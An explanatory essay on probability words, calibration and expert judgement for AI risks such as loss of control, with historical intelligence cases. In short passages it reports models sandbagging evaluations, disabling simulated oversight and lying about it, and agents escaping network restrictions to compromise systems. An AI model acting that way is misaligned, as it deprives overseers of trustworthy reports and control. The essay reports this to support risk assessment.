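# Expert judgement and probability words in assessing AI risks that are hard to test

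## Why some AI risks are judged and not measured

The risk from an AI system combines the probability that the system causes or worsens some harm with the severity of that harm. For some AI risks, such as fraud with generated voices and images, researchers have documented cases. For others there are no cases, so governments, companies and scientific panels ask experts what they expect. The experts answer with a number or with a probability word, which is a word or phrase such as "likely" or "remote chance". Because readers interpret these words differently, several institutions publish a probability scale, a table that assigns each approved word a numerical range. Sherman Kent of the CIA drew up an early one after a 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists use such scales today, and people who assess AI have started to use them too.

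### What makes a risk hard to test

Most of the uncertainty about advanced AI is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from chance. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) give several reasons for this in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*: there is little historical data, outside researchers cannot access the models' inner workings, and developers train a model on data instead of designing it part by part, so there is no blueprint from which to predict its behaviour.

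Often an AI risk can't be measured because the harm has never happened. For example, no AI system has permanently escaped human control, so nobody can estimate the risk from a past yearly rate, as insurers do with house fires.

Some AI risks cannot be measured because the systems that would pose them do not exist yet. An AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own) would be hard to stop if it could copy itself to rented servers and keep running there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evidence up to December 2025 and found that models could not reliably complete key steps in this process, such as passing a cloud provider's identity checks. However, the length of task that agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Testers can extend that trend, but they can test only the models they have, so they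 must judge how long it will last and which abilities will arrive with it.

Other outcomes depend on people's choices, which testing a model does not reveal. For example, whether a faulty agent could black out a city depends on whether grid operators connect agents to the grid, what permissions they grant, and how much competition pushes them to skimp on safeguards.

Some tests would also cause the harm they are meant to assess. To learn for certain whether a chatbot can help a novice through every step of building a working biological weapon, someone would have to let a novice try to build one. Developers test parts of the task instead. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon.

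Developers can measure a model's capabilities, but Touzet and colleagues stress that a capability score is only one input to a risk estimate. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. To estimate risk from that result, someone also has to judge who would use such an agent, against which targets, and how well the targets would defend themselves. Capability scores are also becoming less trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests, and that in some experiments models scored lower than usual when told that a high score would restrict their deployment.

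### Loss of control in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. Their report grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers.

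The report's section on loss of control says that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. The section gives no probability, range or term from a scale, although the report elsewhere includes forecasts of AI capabilities that its writers developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. Readers therefore can't tell whether the worried experts mean one chance in three or one in a thousand. The section says only that some consider the scenarios "sufficiently likely that they merit attention", which might describe even a one-in-a-thousand chance when extinction is at stake.

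Loss of control over AI would require three things to coincide: AI systems able to undermine human control, a propensity to use the ability in that way, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree about the overall risk because they differ on all three, and the differences multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one expert puts the first at 90%, the second at 50% if the first holds, and the third at 60% if the first two hold. The last two are conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one thing is if another happens. The product of the three is 27%. A second expert's estimates of 30%, 10% and 20% give 0.6%. If loss of control follows whenever all three coincide, the experts' final answers differ by a factor of 45, though their estimates for each step differ by at most a factor of five.

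The laboratory evidence partly supports both views. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. But the agents of 2025 also lost track of long tasks and usually failed in basic ways. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the evidence is not enough to determine whether such behaviour would lead to loss of control.

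Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The tests therefore caused some of the harm they were meant to study. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts, devoted its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (September 2026), to the incident. Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, said in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system. The panel still gave no probability or date for severe loss of control, but it added that it does not take this uncertainty as evidence that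 the systems will stay controllable.

Experts disagree about what the incident is an example of. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats corporate misbehaviour as a technical mystery and overemphasises an abstract risk at the expense of company liability. The panel partly agrees, and names neglected cybersecurity basics as the immediate lesson. But it worries more about the training, which it thinks can leave agents with aims that nobody gave them. The two invented experts should both raise their estimate of the second step if the training caused the incident, but should barely change their estimates if the cause was mostly poor containment.

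### Subjective probability, calibration and the Brier score

The 27% and the 0.6% are subjective probabilities. A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person expects something, given what that person knows. Two people with different information can have different probabilities for the same event without either having made a mistake. For example, someone whose probability for an event is 0.1 would not care whether a prize depended on the event or on drawing a red ball from an urn with 10 red balls and 90 white ones.

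Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. Only a long record can show this, and good calibration alone is not very useful. If a third of events of some kind happen, a forecaster who gives every one a probability of one third is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which will happen.

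Forecasters also get a better Brier score by giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. The score is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.9 to a company releasing a new model by June, 0.7 to a parliament passing an AI bill, and 0.2 to a certain laboratory reporting a security breach. The company releases the model, the bill fails, and the laboratory reports no breach.

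- Model: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- Bill: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49
- Breach: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

The average is 0.54 / 3 = 0.18, slightly better than the 0.25 the forecaster would have scored by answering 0.5 to everything. Nearly all of the penalty came from the forecast about the bill. Three forecasts are too few to show much about the forecaster's skill. Even if 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 were exactly the right probabilities, the expected score would be about 0.15, and one surprise more or less would change the actual score a lot.

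Squaring the error gives people the best expected score when they state the probability they believe. If a person believes the probability is *p* but states *q*, their expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term does not depend on *q*, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so exaggerating or hedging towards 0.5 makes the expected score worse.

None of this gets a grip on one forecast of one event. Tom's Hardware, in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, reported such an estimate, from a departing Anthropic safety researcher, for the next ten years. If the ten years pass and humanity is still here, the estimate survives too: a forecast of, say, 15% gives 85% to exactly that outcome. Had the researcher said 0, the catastrophe would prove the forecast wrong, and had the researcher said 1, its absence would. Every number in between allows for both. (If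 the catastrophe does come, nobody will be left to keep score.)

An outcome can still favour one forecaster over another. If loss of control occurred, it would favour an expert who said 27% over one who said 0.6% by 45 to 1, the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. If it did not occur, the evidence would favour the second expert, but only by 99.4 to 73, or about 1.4 to 1. The absence of a rare catastrophe is therefore weak evidence about which expert gave the better estimate. Assessors are left to check how each expert reasoned, whether the expert's estimates are consistent with each other, and how well the expert has done on questions that already have answers.

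### Likelihood and analytic confidence

A probability of 50% can rest on a great deal of knowledge or on almost none. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times may put the chance of heads at 50%, and another hundred tosses will not change that estimate. Someone who has never heard of a certain AI bill may also give it a 50% chance of passing, but could lower that to 5% after reading one newspaper article.

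Analytic confidence is a separate rating, high, moderate or low, of how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) ties the rating to three things: the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. One sentence can state both likelihood and confidence:

> It is unlikely that an AI agent will copy itself out of a major developer's network in the next year, but analytic confidence in this judgement is low because outside researchers cannot inspect the developers' systems.

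The low confidence means that better evidence could raise or lower the estimate a lot, not that the copying is more probable.

American intelligence analysts would have to split that sentence in two. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), forbids them to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The directive comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which leads the US intelligence agencies, and its stated reason for the rule is to avoid confusion. A hurried reader might, for example, take "unlikely" and "low confidence" together to mean "very unlikely". Some theorists would go further and replace the single probability with two numbers, belief and plausibility, which together show how much the evidence leaves open.

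The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, also distinguishes confidence from probability. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", based on the evidence and how far it agrees. They warn against reading these levels as probabilities, and against writing "about as likely as not" to mean "we do not know". Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, they ask report authors to say so without giving a confidence level or a likelihood.

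By that rule, Bengio and colleagues were right to put no figure on loss of control. But ODNI says its analysts should address the likelihood of the outcome and should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. An American analyst with the same evidence would therefore have been expected to choose a probability word from the scale.

### The current US, UK and IPCC scales

ODNI's scale dates from 2015, and later amendments to the directive deal with training and complaints procedures. The UK government published its current table, the probability yardstick, in March 2025. The IPCC's framework is the oldest. Janzwood noted in *Confident, likely, or both?* that the IPCC had not updated it since 2010, despite complaints that its scales were hard to tell apart. The organisers of a February 2026 workshop still cited the 2010 note in the IPCC's *Background material* (2026),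 which the IPCC has not endorsed.

| US: Directive 203 | UK: probability yardstick | IPCC: likelihood scale |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| **Unlikely**, improbable: 20–45% | **Unlikely**: about 25–35% | **Unlikely**: 0–33% |
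| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to below 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| **Likely**, probable: 55–80% | **Likely**, probable: about 55–75% | **Likely**: 66–100% |
| Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to below 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

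"Likely" and "unlikely" cover different ranges in each column. The three ranges for "likely" overlap only between 66% and 75%, and those for "unlikely" only between about 25% and 33%. For a probability of 40%, an American analyst should write "unlikely" and a British analyst "realistic possibility", while an IPCC author would write "about as likely as not". The IPCC's bands overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", but the American and British bands do not. The British bands also have gaps between them, and a probability of exactly 50% falls into one.

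British analysts use probability words instead of numbers so that readers do not think a judgement is more precise than it is. Where the information allows, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range or a full probability distribution, without the words.

The bottom rows matter most for AI catastrophes, and there a single term can cover very different probabilities. The expert who put loss of control at 27% would call it "unlikely" on all three scales. The other expert's 0.6% is "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC scale and a "remote chance" on the British scale, which uses the same term for a 4% risk. The American scale starts at 1%, so it has no term for 0.6%.

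## Sherman Kent and the 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia

The American scale adapts a chart that Sherman Kent drew up in the 1950s, after he learned that he and his colleagues had agreed on a phrase but understood it differently. Kent had taught European history at Yale. The CIA's director recruited him in 1950 to the new Office of National Estimates, which wrote the joint forecasts of the US intelligence agencies (Davis 2002, *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis*). Kent became its head in 1952 and retired in 1967.

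### What "serious possibility" meant

In early 1951 the office had to judge whether the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia, whose communist leader, Tito, had broken with Moscow three years before. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria were building up their forces. On 13 February the CIA's draft *NIE-29* (1951) said that the possibility of an attack could not be overlooked, but that the evidence neither proved nor disproved an intention to attack. A week later, the CIA's revised *NIE-29* (1951) called an attack a "serious possibility". Neither version gave odds, so the office may have raised its estimate or only chosen a stronger phrase.

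The finished National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 29-51, came out on 20 March. The CIA's *Yugoslavia*, a paper from that May, reproduces its main conclusion. The drafters could not determine whether the Kremlin had decided to attack. The Kremlin might expect a quick success without Western intervention, expect heavy losses because of the West, or be ready for a general war anyway. But the military and propaganda preparations led the drafters to keep the judgement that an attack in 1951 was a "serious possibility".

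About twenty specialists had worked on the text, and a committee of intelligence chiefs had approved it. A few days after it appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. As Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

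The Board's disagreement disturbed Kent even more than the State Department's misreading. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate in five months, and he wondered whether the Board's members had only seemed to agree on the others too. Presumably each member had read the phrase in his own way and assumed that his colleagues read it as he did.

The CIA's follow-up of 4 May, *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951), kept the phrase "serious possibility". It listed new Soviet equipment, Bulgarian troops near the border and harsher propaganda. It said these did not show that an attack would take place, but gave "added emphasis" to the conclusion that an attack was a serious possibility. A reader who did not know the original odds could not tell whether they had gone up.

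No attack came in 1951. On the Brier score, where lower is better, Kent's estimate of 65% scores 0.42, the Board's highest estimate of 80% scores 0.64, and its lowest of 20% scores 0.04. One outcome is weak evidence of their skill, and the phrase they all signed, "serious possibility", cannot be scored.

### Fact, the knowable and the unknowable

Kent explained the Board's task with the example of an officer who is describing aerial photographs. The officer makes three kinds of statement:

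- **Fact:** there is a new airfield at this spot, and its longest runway is 10,000 feet.
- **Judgement of something knowable:** it is "almost certainly" a military airfield. The parked aircraft and the layout make the case about 90% of the way, but the officer has not confirmed it.
- **Judgement of something nobody can yet know:** the other country will "probably" lengthen the runways. Its leaders may not have decided yet, so the officer can reason only from the logic of the situation.

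Whether Yugoslavia would be attacked was knowable only if the Kremlin had already made up its mind. Kent thought that in either case the Board had a duty to settle how likely an attack was and then find words that conveyed that judgement to the reader.

Most forecasts about future AI, such as whether a system will escape human control in the next ten years, are judgements about something nobody can yet know. Claims about today's models are often knowable. For example, a laboratory can find out whether its newest model passes a cloud provider's identity checks, but outsiders have to judge this from circumstantial evidence, as Kent's officer judged the airfield.

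### From eleven phrases to five numbers

Kent worked on the problem with Maxwell Foster, a lawyer on the Board. They began with eleven phrases that seemed to express different degrees of probability, and then attached odds to each. They soon gave this up because intelligence was too inexact to support such fine distinctions, and even where an analyst could work out exact odds, no phrase would convey them exactly to a reader.

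On the second try they started from the numbers and used only five levels. Kent gave each a central figure and a margin, which he qualified with "about":

| Phrase | Central figure and margin | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take 6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take 10 | 20–40% |
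| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take 5 | 2–12% |

The five levels exclude certainty (100%) and impossibility (0%). Kent's own estimate for Yugoslavia, 65%, counts as "probable", and the Board's lowest estimate, 20%, counts as "probably not". If the Board's members had had to choose from this chart in 1951, they would have discovered their disagreement before publishing.

The ranges leave out everything below 2%, from 12% to 20%, from 60% to 63%, and above 99%. The gap above 60% hardly matters, given how rough the margins are. The gap above 12% is more awkward, because if an attack has an 85% chance, it is "probable", but the chart has no phrase for the 15% chance that it will not happen. For catastrophes, the problem is the gap below 2%. An expert who puts the chance of losing control over AI at 0.6% has to choose between "almost certainly not", which starts at 2%, and "impossibility".

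Kent also wrote a note to go with the chart, and its figures differ slightly from the chart's. In the note, "unlikely" means odds of about three to one against, or 25%. The chart puts "probably not", which Kent treated as a synonym, at 30%. Both figures lie between 20% and 40%, so an analyst would pick the same phrase either way, but the reader would infer a different number. "Almost certain" not to happen means a chance of 5% or less in the note and up to 12% on the chart.

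The note was meant to make readers think about the chance that the unlikely thing would happen. If analysts wrote that Castro was unlikely to try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, they meant there was about one chance in four that he would. Kent admitted in a footnote that the wording still caused him trouble. A 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but an analyst who follows the chart and calls it "improbable" will sound more dismissive than intended. Kent advised using a few more words in such cases. The expert in the invented example who put loss of control at 27% has the same problem. "Probably not" is correct on the chart but could easily reassure people whom the number would alarm.

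### "Possible" without an adjective

Kent and Foster's first rule was that nobody should modify the word "possible". Kent illustrated it with ten horses at a starting gate, one of which has three legs. It is possible that any of them will win, but the odds against the three-legged horse are overwhelming. A racegoer has the evidence to say so, but intelligence analysts often don't. Kent wanted them to write "possible" only when something important was neither certain nor impossible and they could not give odds. Readers would then take the unmodified word as a warning to plan for the event, provided that analysts had not listed so many trivial possibilities that readers stopped paying attention.

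In ordinary speech "possible" also means fairly improbable, perhaps below 40%, 30% or 20%. Kent accepted "remotely possible", since everyone understands it as a very low chance. Phrases like "serious possibility" and "highly possible" caused the serious trouble, because the modifier raises the odds implied by "possible" by an unknown amount. Bengio and colleagues' phrase "sufficiently likely" gives readers the same problem the State Department had in 1951.

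A drawback of Kent's rule is that nobody can show a bare "possible" was wrong unless the event turns out to have been certain or impossible all along. Kent knew this, and according to Davis he thought that "may" or "could" conveyed only that the chance was more than 0% and less than 100%. The rule also fits poorly with subjective probability, since an analyst can always arrive at some number, however little evidence supports it. An analyst today could give that number and state low analytic confidence, or state belief and plausibility instead, but Kent's chart offered neither option.

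The people who commissioned the estimates rarely accepted "possible" as an answer. According to Kent, they would ask what the analysts were paid for, or say with regret that they would have to consult people who knew less. The analysts then hedged, sometimes by writing that something would probably continue "if" several other things happened, without giving odds for those things. Once they had to divide an imagined stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not exist yet. They called the result assumptions for planning and printed a red warning across the tables in case somebody separated them from the text.

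### The objections of the "poets"

Several of Kent's colleagues opposed the idea. He called them the "poets" and his own side the "mathematicians", and admitted that he meant the first name to be a little unkind. By his account, they believed that writing about speculative human affairs could convey only a general sense of things, and that it couldn't be helped if the reader took away the wrong message, a view he thought defeatist.

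One poet replied that Kent's project was not mathematical and that Kent belonged with the sociologists, who use artificial definitions to give language a false precision. This is still the main argument against putting numbers on judgements. Kent had already conceded part of it when he dropped the eleven-phrase version. His five wide bands were meant to be no more precise than the evidence.

The same colleague defended rhetoric. He said that expressions like "just possible", "may well" and "doubtless" were useful as people use them in conversation, and that Kent could surely relax the rule now and then. Kent gave the example of a sentence saying that Khrushchev "may well" have had something in the back of his mind, and that it was "distinctly possible" that someone had just primed him. Kent asked what the sentence would lose without "well" and "distinctly". The poets answered that it would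 lose a flavour. Kent agreed, but said that the flavour was that of odds, and that the writer was hinting at odds to avoid stating them.

The poets answered that too, arguing that everybody knows a writer could not have the evidence for "probably" in such a sentence, so any definite term would look silly, and that cutting the sentence would leave the reader with less. When Kent accused them of fudging, they invited him to write something without fudging.

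According to Davis, R. Jack Smith, one of Kent's chief deputies, complained that phrases such as "a 2-to-1 chance" were turning the office into the biggest bookmaker's in town. Kent said he would rather be a bookie than a poet.

The objection Kent found most telling was that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that these readers will not notice the exact meaning a careful writer intended. A writer who aims to convey a general feeling may succeed with them where one who labours over precise terms fails. Kent accepted this and said he deplored it, but he had no other reply. The claim about readers could be tested.

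### What readers took the words to mean

*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* by Wark reported such a test in the same 1964 issue of the CIA's journal as Kent's essay. Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts chose a probability from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten, for each of 41 expressions, or marked it "not applicable". The policy officers got a shorter questionnaire. Wark counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of respondents came within ten percentage points of the most common answer and fewer than 20% rejected the question.

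Sixteen of the 41 expressions passed. The table gives some of the results, with the analysts' figure first and the policy officers' second.

| Expression | Kent's chart | Most common answer | Share within ten points of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 93% | 90%, 90% | 99%, 94% |
| Probably | 75% | 75%, 70% | 90%, 86% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20%, 20% | 85%, 76% |
| Possibly | no odds | 50%, 50% | 53%, 51% |
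| Serious possibility | not allowed | 60%, 70% | 49%, 55% |

Kent was right that people interpret "serious possibility" differently. The main spread of answers ran from 25% to 95%, and the analysts' answers had two peaks. But the policy officers' most common answer was higher than the analysts', so they would not have read the phrase too low, as the State Department did in 1951. On most other phrases where the two groups differed, the policy officers gave the lower figure.

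The results also support Kent's view that readers can agree on what at least some of these words mean, but they fit the upper half of his chart better than the lower half. Wark's respondents put "probably not" and "unlikely" at 10–30%, whereas Kent used them for 20–40%. An analyst who followed the chart and wrote "unlikely" to mean 35% would have sounded more doubtful to these respondents than intended.

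For "possibly", the answer of 50% is hard to interpret. When a respondent marked several adjacent figures, Wark recorded their mean, so someone who followed Kent and marked everything from 10 to 90 was recorded as 50. The figure therefore combines answers from people who meant an even chance and people who meant they could give no odds.

Some critics held that context always changes what such words mean. Wark checked this by putting some of the expressions into sentences from real intelligence documents, with the names changed. For the expressions he compared, the most common answers changed by no more than ten points. He acknowledged that one sentence is not much context. He also ran the survey informally, and suspected that many people who disliked numerical definitions had not returned the form.

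A later test gave less encouraging results. Heuer (1999), in *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, describes how 23 NATO military officers, all used to reading intelligence reports, read sentences that were identical except for the probability expression and gave a percentage for each. They broadly agreed about "better than even" but differed widely on the other expressions. They knew Kent's chart but did not follow it. With only 23 officers, the exact spread means little, but the test suggests that readers will not use a scale just because they have seen it.

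Heuer also tells of an analyst who wrote that a ceasefire "could be broken within a week", meaning a chance of about 30%. A colleague who had helped to write the article thought it meant about 80%. Like the members of Kent's Board, the two had believed that they agreed until someone asked them for numbers. According to Heuer, readers interpret such phrases to fit what they already believe. An ambassador who hears that there is "little chance" of an attack on the embassy might take this to mean one in a hundred and do nothing, or one in four and do a great deal. Heuer's remedy was to put the odds or a percentage range in brackets after the phrase.

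### Why the CIA did not adopt the chart

Some of Kent's colleagues wanted the chart printed inside the back cover of every estimate. Others laughed at it, and some important people never bothered to find out what it was about. Foster, Kent's one firm ally, left early. After that, Kent stopped trying to get people to agree on a vocabulary and settled for nagging them one at a time.

Kent also came to think that a strict chart was impractical. Writers disliked repeating the same five phrases, so they used synonyms, with "we believe" counting as "probable" and "highly likely" as "almost certain". Combined phrases were also a problem. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it likely" ought to mean 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, which no writer intends. Kent ruled that only "likely" should count in such cases. Nobody at the working level could stop a CIA director from adding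 a forbidden phrase to the final text, either.

Even the people who liked to define probability words had adopted conflicting definitions. Photo interpreters used "possible" for roughly what Kent called "probable", and "probable" for what he called "almost certain".

The chart had more success at the Pentagon. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) quotes Kent's later recollection that the Defense Intelligence Agency printed it inside the cover of its estimates and used its vocabulary rigorously. In January 1976 the agency also tried out percentages, with letters from A to C for confidence in the sources. It then asked 750 readers for their opinions. Most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages, but few liked the letters, so the agency kept only the percentages.

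The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably faded out within a few years. In 1982 a senior intelligence officer wrote that the poets seemed to be back on top. Marchio thinks one of the main reasons for the decline was that the officials who had pushed for the practice left. Some analysts also feared that readers would mistake a hunch for a measurement, and one recalled that the agency had not consistently tracked how accurate its judgements were, so nobody could check its calibration.

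When the CIA republished Kent's essay, its editors noted that his efforts to quantify judgements "did not prevail", and the agencies had no common official scale until 2015. In *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, Kesselman (2008) counted the terms that analysts had used in their key judgements since the 1950s and found little consistency. The most common by far was "will", with more than 700 uses. In Wark's survey, 91% of the analysts and 91% of the policy officers took "will" to mean a probability of at least 90%.

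## The bin Laden compound and the scoring of intelligence forecasts

In the spring of 2011, President Obama's advisers gave him percentage odds that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but Obama still found the discussion confusing. American intelligence officers had followed a man they took for bin Laden's former courier to the compound, but the occupant might have been another terrorist, a drug dealer or some other rich recluse.

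### The estimates and the president's "50/50"

*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reconstructs a March 2011 meeting from journalists' accounts. The leader of the CIA team on the case put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound as high as 95%. Michael Morell, a senior intelligence official, said 60%. Most others said about 80%. The lowest figure, 30% or 40% depending on the account, came from a "Red Team" whose job was to argue against the evidence.

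The advisers had all seen the same intelligence, so Morell thought they differed because of their past experience. Taking part in the debate over Iraq's supposed weapons nine years earlier had made him wary of partial evidence. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion" and concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that this was too low. They imagine two urns that look alike, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. Someone who picks an urn blindly and draws a marble has a 60% chance of getting a red one, because 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%. Anyone who acts as if the chance were lower is giving extra weight to the first urn without a reason. If the 80% figure is twice as credible as the 40% figure, the chance rises to 67%. Equal weights on 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% give 69%.

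The answer does not depend much on whom one trusts. If the president had ignored both the Red Team and the team leader, whom some suspected of wishful thinking, the remaining estimates of 60% and 80% would have averaged 70%. Weighting each estimate by the number of people who held it would have given a higher figure than weighting the estimates equally, since most people were near 80%.

Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest two reasons for the president's lower figure. People often fall back on 50/50 when a question seems complicated, and they shade their estimates towards caution. When they shade an estimate, they confuse how likely something is with how bad it would be to get it wrong. A cautious person gives a lower probability that a raid will find its target, but a higher probability of a terrorist attack. A president who fears a failed raid can instead require a higher probability of success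 before ordering one, without changing the estimate.

Averaging forecasts works only if everyone has the same evidence. Suppose two analysts start from a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. The average is 35%, but an analyst who knew both facts should go higher than either estimate. If the two facts are independent pieces of evidence, Bayes's rule gives about 84%.

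Bin Laden was in the compound, so the team leader's estimate of 95% gets a Brier score of 0.0025, the president's 50% gets 0.25, and a Red Team estimate of 40% gets 0.36. Friedman and Zeckhauser do not treat the successful raid as proof that the discussion before it was sound, since a bad process can still lead to a good outcome.

### Confidence as the value of waiting

The spread of figures conveyed to Obama both how likely bin Laden was to be there and how shaky the evidence was. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, described the figures as percentages of confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser wanted the advisers to give one probability and a separate statement of confidence.

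They also wanted to change what the confidence statement was about. If the president has to act today, a 70% chance is worth the same to him whether it rests on good evidence or thin evidence. The quality of the evidence matters when he can wait for more. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore proposed that analysts state an estimate's "responsiveness", meaning how far it might move within a set period. They gave three invented cases, all starting from 70%:

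| New evidence expected within a month | Where the estimate might then stand |
|---|---|
| None | 60%, 70% or 80%, each equally likely |
| Some | 0% (a 5% chance), 50% (20%) or 80% (75%) |
| Possibly decisive | 0% (a 15% chance), 70% (50%) or 100% (35%) |

The possible future estimates in each row must average 70%, because analysts who expect to raise their estimate next month should raise it now. Waiting is most useful in the last case, though each week also gave bin Laden another chance to notice the surveillance and leave. By April 2011 the agencies may have tried nearly every way of learning about the compound. If so, waiting could have been pointless even if confidence was low.

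Combining the estimates would have given Obama a clearer briefing, but someone would have had to decide how much each colleague's estimate counted, and the president would have seen only the result. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that he had to make that decision anyway, and that he knew less about the analysts than they knew about each other.

### How Directive 203 came about and what it requires

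The rules that now govern such judgements stem partly from a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, which wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. According to the National Intelligence University (2024), the estimate gave confidence levels without explaining them. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to pass a law in 2004 requiring checks on whether intelligence reports "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence". The first version of Directive 203, issued in 2007, required analysts to state their confidence and give the basis for it, but did not define the levels.

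Around the same time, the National Intelligence Council, which produces the national estimates, began printing a box that explained its terms. The box in its 2007 estimate on Iran showed seven likelihood terms, evenly spaced from "remote" to "almost certainly". Senior readers still complained about confusing statements of confidence. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered the Council and the writers of the president's daily briefing to state likelihood and confidence separately. The 2015 version of the directive extended this to all the agencies by banning analysts from mixing the two in one sentence. It also attached percentages to the seven terms.

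ODNI gives analysts two sets of synonymous probability terms, with "likely" in one and "probable" in the other, and strongly encourages them not to mix the sets. Analysts who do must note that the terms mean the same thing. They should also explain where the uncertainty comes from, name developments that would change the judgement, and state whether the judgement has changed since the last report. That last rule would have helped readers of the May 1951 review on Yugoslavia.

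The directive gives analysts no method for choosing a probability or for combining the estimates of colleagues who disagree, and it still does not define high, moderate and low confidence. Agencies must review their reports against the standards but need not record which forecasts came true. The academic critique *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* points out that this approach assumes good reasoning leads to more accurate judgements.

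The rule against stating likelihood and confidence in the same sentence did not end the confusion, and agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018. The National Intelligence University attributes the confusion partly to the overlap between the two ideas, since the same evidence determines both. It gives the example of an analyst who writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then adds in a new sentence that confidence is low, which makes no more sense than saying both in one sentence.

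Analysts also avoid using the scale. In January 2017 the agencies published an assessment of Russian interference in the previous year's US election. Its key judgements gave confidence levels but used none of the approved likelihood terms. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers could not tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less likely or only trusted the evidence less. A contributor to The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage of them used the directive's framework, and calls it "restrictive and cumbersome".

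### Scoring Canadian intelligence forecasts

Between March 2005 and December 2011, one part of the Canadian government kept the records needed to score its forecasts. Fifteen analysts covering the Middle East and Africa wrote a number from 0 to 10 beside each forecast in the internal drafts of their reports. In a typical forecast, an analyst judged it "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The finished reports included only the words.

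Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts, using two outside experts to determine what had happened in each case. The average Brier score was 0.074. Giving the overall frequency of the forecast events as the probability every time would have scored 0.240. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and senior analysts did better than junior ones.

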